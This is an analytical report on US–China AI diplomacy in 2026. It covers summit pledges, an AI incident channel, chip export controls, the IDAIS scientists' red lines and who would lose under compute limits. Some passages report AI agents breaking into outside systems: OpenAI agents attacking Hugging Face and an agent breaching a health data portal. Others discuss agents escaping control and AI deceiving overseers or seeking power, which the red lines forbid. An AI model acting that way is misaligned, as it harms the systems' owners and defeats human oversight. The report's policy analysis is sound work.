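In the spring of 2026 the Trump administration changed its mind, after Anthropic had built Claude Mythos, a model that officials and the industry regarded as an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to break into government databases, banks and healthcare systems. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals had led to quiet discussions, before Trump's visit to Beijing, about an emergency channel. The Wall Street Journal, cited by Fudan University, reported that the two sides were considering the risks of advanced models failing unexpectedly, autonomous weapons behaving uncontrollably, and criminals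 or terrorists using open-source models in attacks.

The visit lasted from 13 to 15 May. Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who leads China's trade talks, and Cai Qi, another senior official, joined Xi and Wang Yi at the main meeting, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and a group of business leaders travelled with Trump. Neither the Chinese readout nor the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) mentions AI, though the latter covers yttrium, beef and 200 Boeing aircraft.

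On 19 May, four days after the visit, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Americans had confirmed it only loosely, in television interviews that Geopolitechs transcribed. Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Trump said he wanted some guardrails but thought it hard to agree on them "when we are competing with each other".

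Washington was partly loosening its controls at the time. According to researchers at Fudan University, Reuters reported during the visit that the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each. Nvidia had delivered none when the researchers wrote later that month. They partly blamed the American conditions, which gave the US government a share of the revenue and routed the chips through the United States for testing, raising Chinese fears of tampering. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that chip controls had not been a major topic in Beijing. Trump first said the subject had not come up, then said it had.

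The Fudan researchers called chips the most practical and easily checked test of each side's sincerity in the AI dialogue. They thus saw the controls and the talks as connected, even though the two governments had not formally linked them.

### Washington and the incident channel

After the Beijing summit, the trade negotiators ran the AI talks. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported in July that Bessent would lead the American side in the first official AI dialogue of Trump's presidency, planned for September. On 20 September He Lifeng met Bessent and Greer in New York for economic and trade consultations. The Xinhua report carried by China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI, at the end, which states that the teams also held dialogues on the subject. The trade teams already met often, so the AI talks could use an existing channel.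 The same officials were also bargaining over tariffs, minerals and chips, which makes it easier for either side to trade concessions on one issue for concessions on another.

Xi then spent three days in Washington. At the White House, he told Trump that the two leading AI powers were responsible for keeping the technology under human control, as Moneycontrol's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026) reported. Both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A White House fact sheet released on 25 September also announced a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with its next meeting due by November. The trade truce had put new technology restrictions on hold, so tensions over chips were lower than at any other point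 in the series of meetings.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that the governments had not said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would tell the other. By then they had two recent cases to consider, the July attack on Hugging Face and a breach of a government health data portal that Australia attributed to an OpenAI agent.

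Specialists interviewed by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, suggested what the channel might cover:

- Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge expected notice when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.
- Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
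- Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. She wanted any incident affecting nuclear command systems to reach the two leaders quickly.

Triolo also said that, for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, so that it knew what to warn the other about. The two would then need a common threshold for notifying each other, and probably technical staff to run the system. He thought the channel could survive periods of tension if both sides protected the sensitive information that passed through it.

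An incident channel therefore requires some reporting by companies, as a compute agreement would, but the information is quite different. A government can warn that an agent has escaped without disclosing how many chips its developer owns or how large a model it is training.

### Shenzhen, three days after the new rule

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, Bessent said that work on the AI dialogue had already begun, on Trump's orders, ahead of the next summit, as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 11 November. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and to open a direct line for prompt warnings. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, he also said they would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen.

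On 16 November the Commerce Department filed its rule on remote access to chips, which took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met at the APEC summit. According to NDTV, Trump sat between Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio at the meeting, and both their departments had helped draft the new restrictions. Bessent was leading the American side of the AI dialogue while his department helped tighten the controls China most resents.

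Beijing had protested and threatened countermeasures but did not cancel the meeting. Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The Fudan researchers had suggested in May that chips were the test of American sincerity. By that standard Washington had just failed, but Xi still chose to discuss AI.

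The two governments have given different accounts of what the leaders agreed. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to the Chinese summary in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese side also reported a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, NDTV noted, at a time when Washington had published no account of its own. (The summary in Global Times still used the term "artificial intelligence", although the White House had said in September that both sides would call it "super intelligence".)

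The more specific pledge is that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed to this, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement released after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

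Until China confirms the military pledge, it rests on Bessent's recollection of a private conversation. Xi's phrase about human control does not prove that he made the pledge, because he had used almost the same words in a general sense in July and September. China's silence does not show that Bessent invented it, either. In May, Beijing announced a dialogue that was missing from the White House fact sheet, and Washington later confirmed it in writing.

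Bessent also described the pledge in two ways in the interview, saying at one point that it covered "any military decisions" and at another only that no "major military operation" could begin without a human. A drone that picks its own target might break the first version but probably not the second. The word "involved" is also vague, since an officer who approves a computer's list of targets in a few seconds is involved in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

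Trump ruled out anything more ambitious before the talks began. He told APEC leaders that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of it, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Such regulation would presumably include a negotiated ceiling on compute.

The governments were also supposed to settle the details of the incident channel that day. As of late November, neither appears to have published them or announced a separate session of the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The leaders' conversation may have served as the November meeting, or officials may have met without announcing it. Bessent defended the new restrictions, saying that remote access "has been curtailed" and that China could still buy nothing more advanced than the H200. Trump and Xi expect to meet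 again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The record by level of agreement

| Level | What the governments agreed | Chip controls around that time | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking | Official talks, approved at Woodside (2023) and held in Geneva (2024); a new dialogue, agreed in Beijing and named in Washington (2026) | Wider chip definition took effect two days after Woodside; Washington approved some H200 sales around the Beijing summit | A public agenda and a regular schedule |
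| Warning of incidents | A channel for AI incidents, announced in Washington (September 2026) | New restrictions on hold under the trade truce | A definition of an incident, and a list of what each side must report |
| Rules of conduct | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons, Lima (2024); human involvement in military decisions, Shenzhen (2026), on Bessent's account | Diffusion rule followed Lima by two months; remote-access rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting | A text for the Shenzhen pledge, and verification for both |
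| Limits on compute | Nothing | In force throughout | A public proposal from either government |

### What the sequence can show

The controls do not rule out all agreement with China on AI. China approved talks two days before one set of restrictions took effect and was hosting Trump when another did. It accepted a rule on nuclear weapons and a channel for incidents even though it regarded the whole policy as containment.

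The controls may still have made these talks less productive. The best evidence is the Geneva meeting, which both sides agree China used to object to the controls. But Sullivan's account suggests that the Chinese delegates cared little about runaway AI anyway, and the main success of 2024 came six months later in Lima, with the controls essentially unchanged. It is impossible to know what the same officials would have achieved if Washington had never restricted chips.

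The talks have also stopped and started for reasons other than chips. They lapsed when a new American administration lost interest, and resumed when Mythos frightened both governments. Then OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems, which made a theoretical worry practical. Over the same months, the trade truce gave Beijing tariff relief to protect and a reason to keep Trump friendly. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told NDTV's syndicated correspondent that Trump was Xi's best option for stopping a spiral of further export controls. On her reading, the warmth in Shenzhen was partly a response to the November rule and is weak evidence of how much Xi wants an agreement on AI. With only six meetings and so many other things changing at once, nobody can isolate the effect of the controls.

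Neither government is known to have proposed limits on compute at these meetings, so China has had none to refuse. American reluctance would explain the absence of proposals at least as well as Chinese resentment of the controls. Shortly before the Beijing summit, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that US policymakers had almost no appetite even for formal talks with China on AI governance, because they saw a winner-take-all race. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, said after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear, according to VOA.

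The agreements so far have also not required either country to give up any chips. China could promise to keep a human in charge of nuclear weapons and to telephone when an AI agent escapes without accepting its inferior position in compute. A compute cap would have to settle that position, so China's willingness to make these promises is weak evidence that it would sign a cap. Cancelling a session of the dialogue and citing the November rule would be much more direct evidence of harm from the controls, but so far Beijing has threatened retaliation and kept talking.

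## What have Chinese and Western experts agreed about limits in unofficial talks?

Chinese and Western experts have gone further in unofficial talks on AI than their governments in official ones. In March 2024 a group that included the head of a leading Chinese AI company listed five things no AI system should do, and asked governments to register large training runs. But the group has not made a compute cap one of its main recommendations, and its latest statement is about keeping dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists.

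### How unofficial talks reach governments

Diplomats call unofficial talks Track II and official talks Track I. In Track II, a university, charity or think tank invites scientists, executives and former officials, who speak for themselves and bind no government. They can explore ideas that a serving diplomat might avoid for fear of seeming to offer a concession. Some of these groups publish little, including the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, which hold their dialogue on AI and national security largely in private.

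The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have a much fuller public record. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University started the series in 2023 with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The non-profit Safe AI Forum runs the meetings.

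Participants discuss research and regulation, draft a joint statement, and then take it to people with power. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 presented their statement to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm". They briefed policymakers in Venice later that year, and Chinese officials and technology executives in Shanghai in 2025. The organisers are the source for the officials' enthusiasm, which does not commit the officials to anything.

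Such contacts may matter more if governments later decide they want an agreement. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives the example of permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. American specialists already knew Soviet experts when the United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union. A lack of earlier contact hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan.

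### Five statements, from Ditchley to London

The first dialogue took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, from 18 to 20 October 2023, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Four of the 19 signatories worked at Chinese institutions. The group recommended mandatory registration for anyone who creates, sells or uses a model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies.

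A government may not know whether a model exceeds a capability threshold until the developer has trained it. At the second dialogue, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, the group added compute as a criterion. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the participants asked governments to immediately start registering AI models and training runs "above certain compute or capability thresholds".

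Thirteen of the 24 signatories came from Chinese institutions. They included Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI developer Zhipu; Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok; Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI; and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. With their Western colleagues, they agreed that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
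- act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

The signatories did not say how many FLOP should trigger registration. Each country's register would cover only developers within its own borders, so the US government would not learn about Chinese training runs unless the Chinese government shared the information. A developer could also register a run of any size and then go ahead with it.

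The red lines might restrict training more than the register would. The signatories wanted developers to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the red lines. A developer that could not would presumably have to stop, however little compute it had used. Liu Chong, the Chinese analyst who opposes a single fixed threshold, takes a similar position.

For enforcement, the group proposed making a country's access to global markets depend on an international audit of its AI rules. Like the chip controls, this would work by denying access, but every country would face the same test. The signatories also wanted to prevent the spread of the most dangerous technologies while giving everyone broad access to the benefits of AI. American officials could cite the first goal to defend the chip controls, and Chinese officials could cite the second to oppose them.

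Governments have not set up this system. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they arguably came close to the red line on cyberattacks, but no international body existed to judge whether they had crossed it.

The scientists said more about enforcement in Venice in September 2024. Their statement, published in Noema as *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, proposed that developers demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems would not cross the Beijing red lines. An international body could later set standards for verifying how each country enforced this requirement. The signatories, who included Yao, Fu and Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, also asked for more money for verification research, so that governments could check what developers and other states told them about safety. This request may be the group's most useful recommendation for a future compute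 limit, since neither government is likely to accept one it cannot check.

The Shanghai meeting in July 2025 dealt with AI systems that deceive people or escape their control. The participants called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines", again with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. The signatories included Wei Kai and Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank linked to China's industry ministry.

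The fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed its statement, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The full text appears in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories warned that criminals and terrorists with very few resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and that biological misuse would soon follow. They wrote that leading AI countries, particularly the United States and China, had a special responsibility to coordinate.

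In London the group also proposed a binding limit on model releases. Governments and developers would set thresholds of cyber capability, and a model that reached one would have to be tested before release and might be delayed. The signatories wanted this in "a legal compact" because they thought voluntary promises were insufficient. They regarded delays as particularly important for open-weight models, which developers cannot recall once people have downloaded them. Many leading Chinese companies release open-weight models, so the Chinese signatories endorsed a rule that would burden their own country's industry. But the rule would apply to the release of finished models, and the London statement contains no limit on compute or on the size of a training run.

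### Other meetings and promises

Singapore hosts a broader exchange on AI safety research. At its 2025 meeting, more than 100 experts from 11 countries agreed on a list of research priorities, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. A second meeting in May 2026 led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), which took account of the spread of autonomous AI agents. Scientists can agree on which problems to study without deciding how much compute anyone may use, so these lists provide little evidence about support for a ceiling.

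Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies AI risks and promotes good practice, brings foreign and Chinese experts together inside China. In July 2025 it held a safety forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Premier Li Qiang gave the opening remarks, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the IDAIS statement there that week. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, Tse said the Chinese AI community is less concerned than the American one with when AGI will arrive or whether AI will start to improve itself, and more interested in practical uses. This fits Jake Sullivan's impression that Chinese officials in Geneva found talk of runaway AI abstract. People who do not expect such a system soon have less reason to want a limit on the compute that might produce it.

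In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*, which are much like those that companies had made at an AI summit in Seoul that year (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The signatories promise to name a person responsible for safety, set "realistic" risk baselines and test models rigorously before release. Each company sets its own baselines, so the commitments require no agreement with a foreign government or competitor.

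Zhang Peng of Zhipu went further in October 2025 by signing an open statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Among eight leading developers, three of them Chinese, he was the only corporate leader to sign, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025). The US government had put his company on the Entity List in January 2025.

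### How the 2025 study ranks compute

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for common ground between the two countries in documents written for domestic audiences. They collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws, technical standards, company white papers and reports on new models. Researchers read each document in its original language and sorted 430 passages by the risk or governance method they discussed. Two authors then independently graded how much the countries overlapped on each subject and resolved disagreements by discussion.

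They graded the overlap as strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if the two sides agreed in part but with important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or priorities. The main results on governance were:

| Overlap | Methods of governance |
|---|---|
| Strong | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
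| Moderate | Licensing or registration; testing models; simulated attacks on them; outside audits; watermarking |
| Weak | Input controls; risk assessments; disclosure; liability; pilot schemes |

Compute comes under input controls, which the study defines as restrictions or conditions on the sale, distribution or use of data or computing power. Both the American chip controls and a mutual compute cap would fit this definition. The study discusses only the subjects with strong or moderate overlap, so it does not explain the weak grade for input controls. The grade might reflect the dispute over chips or unrelated differences in the rules on training data, so it is not good evidence that China opposes a limit on compute.

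Registration has fared better, and it can also depend on compute. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 FLOP for models trained on biological sequences. China's existing registration system depends on a service's ability to influence public opinion or mobilise people, but two draft AI laws written by Chinese scholars and industry experts propose registration or licensing that might depend on a model's compute or capability. Participants in the Beijing dialogue had also combined compute and capability tests.

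Donald Trump has since rescinded Biden's order, which removed much of the American side of this overlap. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from that order. The authors acknowledge this problem and see more continuity between the two presidents on chip controls than on safety. They left out international declarations, so the IDAIS statements did not affect the grades. The first author, Saad Siddiqui, works for the Safe AI Forum and signed the Venice and Shanghai statements, which may incline him to value such dialogues.

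Siddiqui and his co-authors would leave compute thresholds and registration to unofficial talks. They suggest an existing dialogue between Yale Law School and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences could take up both subjects. They recommend that official talks cover tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep advanced models from non-state actors.

### What the chip controls do to these exchanges

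The controls have not stopped the meetings. Chinese scientists attended the IDAIS meeting at Ditchley the day after the US announced the October 2023 rules, and IDAIS has met four more times since. But attendance does not show how openly people spoke or who declined an invitation.

Zilan Qian, who writes about AI policy, argues in *Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls "AI Safety"* that Americans damage these exchanges when they describe the controls as a safety measure, because it makes Chinese experts less willing to cooperate on other safety problems. She describes American researchers who presented their work on export controls to Chinese colleagues or assumed that those colleagues supported the policy. She cites the saying "your butt decides your head", meaning that people's opinions depend on their situation.

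*Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a reply to Qian in the newsletter Silicon Ranch, agrees that the controls create winners and losers and that Americans should not expect Chinese help with them. But it argues that the risk of catastrophe is lower when fewer countries have powerful AI, so the controls improve safety even if Chinese researchers resent them. Qian and her critic disagree more about what counts as safety than about how Chinese researchers react.

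The reply also describes a way to continue both policies. The US government and RAND can work on the controls while other organisations, such as Concordia AI and METR (an American group that tests AI models), talk to Chinese experts. Even if those experts distrust Washington, they might still build relationships with people who have nothing to do with the controls. The author ranks this combination above controls alone, and controls alone above engagement alone, and compares the combination to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons while cooperating on nuclear power safety.

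The institutions are harder to separate than the author suggests. The reply's example of an organisation that works on denial is RAND, which has also published advice on how to engage China. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the Venice and Shanghai statements, while the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants tighter chip controls. It is unclear whether Chinese scientists distinguish between the two men's positions.

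Dividing the work between institutions also seems to suit some subjects better than others. Experts can compare tests for dangerous capabilities without mentioning chips, but to design a compute cap they would have to discuss how many chips each country has and where they are. A Chinese expert who gave an honest estimate of China's smuggled or rented chips could help American officials enforce the export controls, so the controls might make Chinese experts less willing to speak freely.

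The controls also affect what Americans are willing to share. RAND points out that safety research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which are particularly valuable to Chinese developers who cannot buy the best chips. RAND therefore considers it safer to talk about risk management and incident reporting than to exchange technical research. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, is less cautious and would probably share a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, even with an adversary. He wants unofficial talks to handle the less sensitive subjects and treats binding agreements as a bonus.

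Silicon Ranch suggests that the United States could stop all chip sales to China but let Chinese companies rent computing power widely, with monitoring for dangerous uses. It acknowledges that China would probably find this condescending. Washington moved the other way in November 2026 by restricting remote access.

### How close the signatories are to Chinese policy

None of the Chinese signatories could commit their government, but several work in organizations close to it. Some are employed by the Beijing Academy of AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which are state-backed, as *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes. Wei Kai of CAICT chairs a working group in the industry alliance behind the December 2024 commitments. People in these positions probably would not keep signing statements that the authorities strongly opposed. Their signatures therefore suggest that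 Beijing tolerates the red lines, but not that it has adopted them.

Some official Chinese proposals resemble those from the unofficial talks. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American institute that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, quotes the Chinese Foreign Ministry's support for an international AI institution within the United Nations framework. The IDAIS participants also want an international body, but they give it the more specific task of setting standards for red lines and verifying compliance.

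The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns against reading too much into promises by Chinese scientists and companies. It argues that the Communist Party's plans to use AI to build national strength severely constrain these scientists and companies, and that the state's idea of safety includes political control. Siddiqui and colleagues found an example in a CAICT test of AI models, which put hazardous chemicals in the same broad category as gambling and pornography. The testers checked whether a model produced forbidden content, whereas American officials wanted to know whether it made a weapon easier to build.

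Some evidence suggests that international contacts have influenced China. In a study of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the body to a small group of Chinese scientists who began to worry about AI in the late 2010s. It concludes that including prominent Chinese figures in the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park and in an international statement on extinction risk helped make AI safety a legitimate subject for Chinese policy. Neither the summit nor the statement was part of IDAIS, though some of the same people were involved.

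The evidence of influence is weaker in other cases. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, urged cooperation on AI risks in talks with Xi Jinping in 2023. Xi approved official talks that November, but he may have done so anyway. A month after the London dialogue, Scott Bessent spoke of keeping powerful models from non-state actors, but the alarm over Mythos is enough to explain his remarks. Influence can also be temporary. Siddiqui and colleagues report that in 2024 a Chinese standards committee added the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons to a draft safety standard, then removed it from a later draft.

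None of this evidence concerns compute. Chinese officials have had the Beijing statement since March 2024 but are not known to have adopted its proposal to register training runs by compute. Leading American AI developers are also poorly represented. Bowman is the only employee of one on IDAIS's lists for the first four dialogues, while the Chinese signatories include senior figures from Zhipu, ByteDance and the start-up StepFun. OpenAI, Google and Meta have no current employees on those lists, although any compute cap would have to cover their data centres.

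## Who would lose from a compute limit when one side holds far more compute?

Some limits on compute would keep China in second place, while others would require the United States to give up far more than China. A freeze on chips would preserve the American lead, because each country would keep what it has. An equal ceiling set at China's level would make American companies switch off most of their chips. The effect of a limit on compute per training run would depend on where negotiators set it.

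### How much compute each country has

Researchers estimate national compute from company accounts, customs records and satellite images. They usually express it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same combined speed. Their estimates of China's share of the world total range from 5 to 15 per cent, depending on what they count.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, published the most recent estimate in October 2026 in *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of data and reports. It estimates that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Epoch based these shares on where chips end up, using customs records and including the chips that China makes itself.

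Chinese companies own less than that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that they held just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. Google had about 25 per cent. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

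*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to attribute 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 5.5 per cent, to China. These ownership figures leave out smuggled chips. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median would raise China's share to about 9 per cent, and the full range gives 7 to 13 per cent. Another 3.36 million chips belong to smaller companies or unknown owners, so China's true share could be higher still.

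An older method counts only the large computing clusters that researchers can identify. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers 500 of them and gives the United States about 75 per cent of their total performance and China 15 per cent. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch's data on Chinese clusters as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China reveals little about its computing infrastructure.

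All these methods miss the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A rented chip in Malaysia counts as Malaysian if researchers sort by location, and as the cloud provider's if they sort by ownership. The omission could be large, judging by the Institute for Progress's forecast for such rentals. But the estimates may also overstate the performance of Chinese chips. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI compute in China, but Epoch AI warns that the rated speed of Huawei's chips may not reflect their real performance. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also cautions against relying on operations per second alone.

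The United States leads China in AI compute by about 5 to 1 in known clusters, 7 to 1 by location, and at least 13 to 1 by ownership.

### A worked comparison at ten to one

This illustration uses a ratio of ten to one, from within that range. One side can put 100,000 chips into a training run and the other 10,000. Each chip has a peak rate of 10^15 operations per second and achieves 40 per cent of it. In 90 days, the larger side can complete a run of about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP and the smaller side a run of about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

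| Limit | Larger side | Smaller side | Ratio of largest 90-day runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Trains up to 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP | Trains up to 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 10 to 1 |
| Training-run limit of 10^26 FLOP | Reaches the limit in 29 days | Needs 289 days to reach it | 3.2 to 1 |
| Freeze on stocks | Keeps 100,000 chips | Keeps 10,000 chips | 10 to 1 |
| Both stocks halved | Retires 50,000 chips | Retires 5,000 chips | 10 to 1 |
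| Equal ceiling of 10,000 chips | Retires 90,000 chips | Retires none | 1 to 1 |

Over 90 days, the training-run limit restricts only the larger side. The smaller side would also have a fixed target, because about 32,000 chips would be enough to reach the limit in 90 days. More chips than that would not let either side train a larger model, but they would let it train faster or train several models at once.

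Who loses depends on where the limit is set. At 10^25 FLOP, the larger side would reach the limit in 3 days and the smaller in 29, so it would restrict both. At 10^27, the larger side would need 289 days, so the limit would hardly affect either side. A negotiator who wanted to restrict only the other country would therefore look for a limit between the two countries' largest possible training runs.

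In reality, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would probably restrict China as well as the United States. Epoch AI estimates in *Huawei Horinger* that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents. If the whole site could work on one model at the speeds assumed above, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 36 days. Epoch AI puts its capacity at 7 per cent of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which would need two and a half days on the same assumptions. Over 90 days, Horinger could complete a run of 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP and Colossus 2 one of 3.6 × 10^27, so a limit of 10^27 would restrict only the American site. These run sizes are generous upper bounds, because Huawei may divide the site among many customers and its chips may run well below their rated speed.

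The United States would lose much more under an equal ceiling. China had perhaps 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, while the five largest American owners had about 14 million. A national ceiling of 2 million would make those five companies retire at least 12 million between them. The negotiators could set the ceiling higher, but China would then need more chips to reach it. In the example, a ceiling of 50,000 chips would make the larger side retire half its stock, while the smaller side could in principle grow fivefold. If the larger side refused to sell it chips, the smaller side might stay near 10,000 for years.

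The negotiators would also have to decide which country's allowance compute counts against. If they decided by the location of the chips, a Chinese company could rent compute in Malaysia without using up China's allowance. Those rentals would count against China if the limit followed the nationality of the user, as the American rule on remote access does. But American companies also own and rent chips in many other countries, so the United States might also regret such a strict rule.

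### What the example leaves out

Developers also use compute for smaller experiments and for running finished models. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the leading AI developers. A limit on training runs would not restrict any of this compute.

In the example, the larger side reaches 10^26 FLOP on day 29 and can use its chips for other work during the remaining 61 days. In that time they can perform about 2.1 × 10^26 operations, nearly seven times as many as the smaller side can perform in the full 90 days. The larger side could train two more models at the limit or run thousands of experiments, and it could serve far more customers. A training-run limit would therefore narrow the gap between the two sides' largest models much more than the gap between their AI industries.

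Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Shutting down the chips that serve customers would therefore cost American companies much more revenue than Chinese ones, which gives Washington a commercial reason to prefer a limit on training runs to a cap.

Even a cap might restrict the running of models less than it appears to. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Running agents depends on a chip's memory and connections as well as its speed. If a freeze counted only operations per second, a country could run more agents without breaking the rule by replacing its chips with equally fast ones that had better memory. The country with access to the best memory chips, currently the United States, would gain most.

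Better algorithms loosen any fixed compute limit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite research suggesting that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a 10^26 FLOP run a year from now would produce a model that would take 3 × 10^26 FLOP today, and the same run two years from now would produce one that would take 9 × 10^26. The smaller side would benefit too, because in about 13 months its 90-day run of 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP would match a 10^26 run of today without extra chips. This assumes that both sides learn of the new methods, but the larger side can run more experiments and might keep the results secret.

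To hold capability steady, the two governments would have to lower the limit by the same factor each year. Starting from 10^26, it would be 3.3 × 10^25 after one year, just above what the smaller side can do in 90 days. After two years it would be 1.1 × 10^25, and a limit that at first restricted only the United States would restrict China as well. Chinese negotiators would therefore need to examine the procedure for changing the limit as closely as the limit itself.

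Progress might not be smooth. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years' normal progress. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that lower limits are also harder to enforce, because a country could break them with a smaller, less conspicuous group of chips.

### A draft agreement with a very low limit

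Scher and his co-authors at MIRI have drafted an agreement, to be led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to report it in advance, use only approved methods and accept monitoring. Smaller runs would need no approval. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models.

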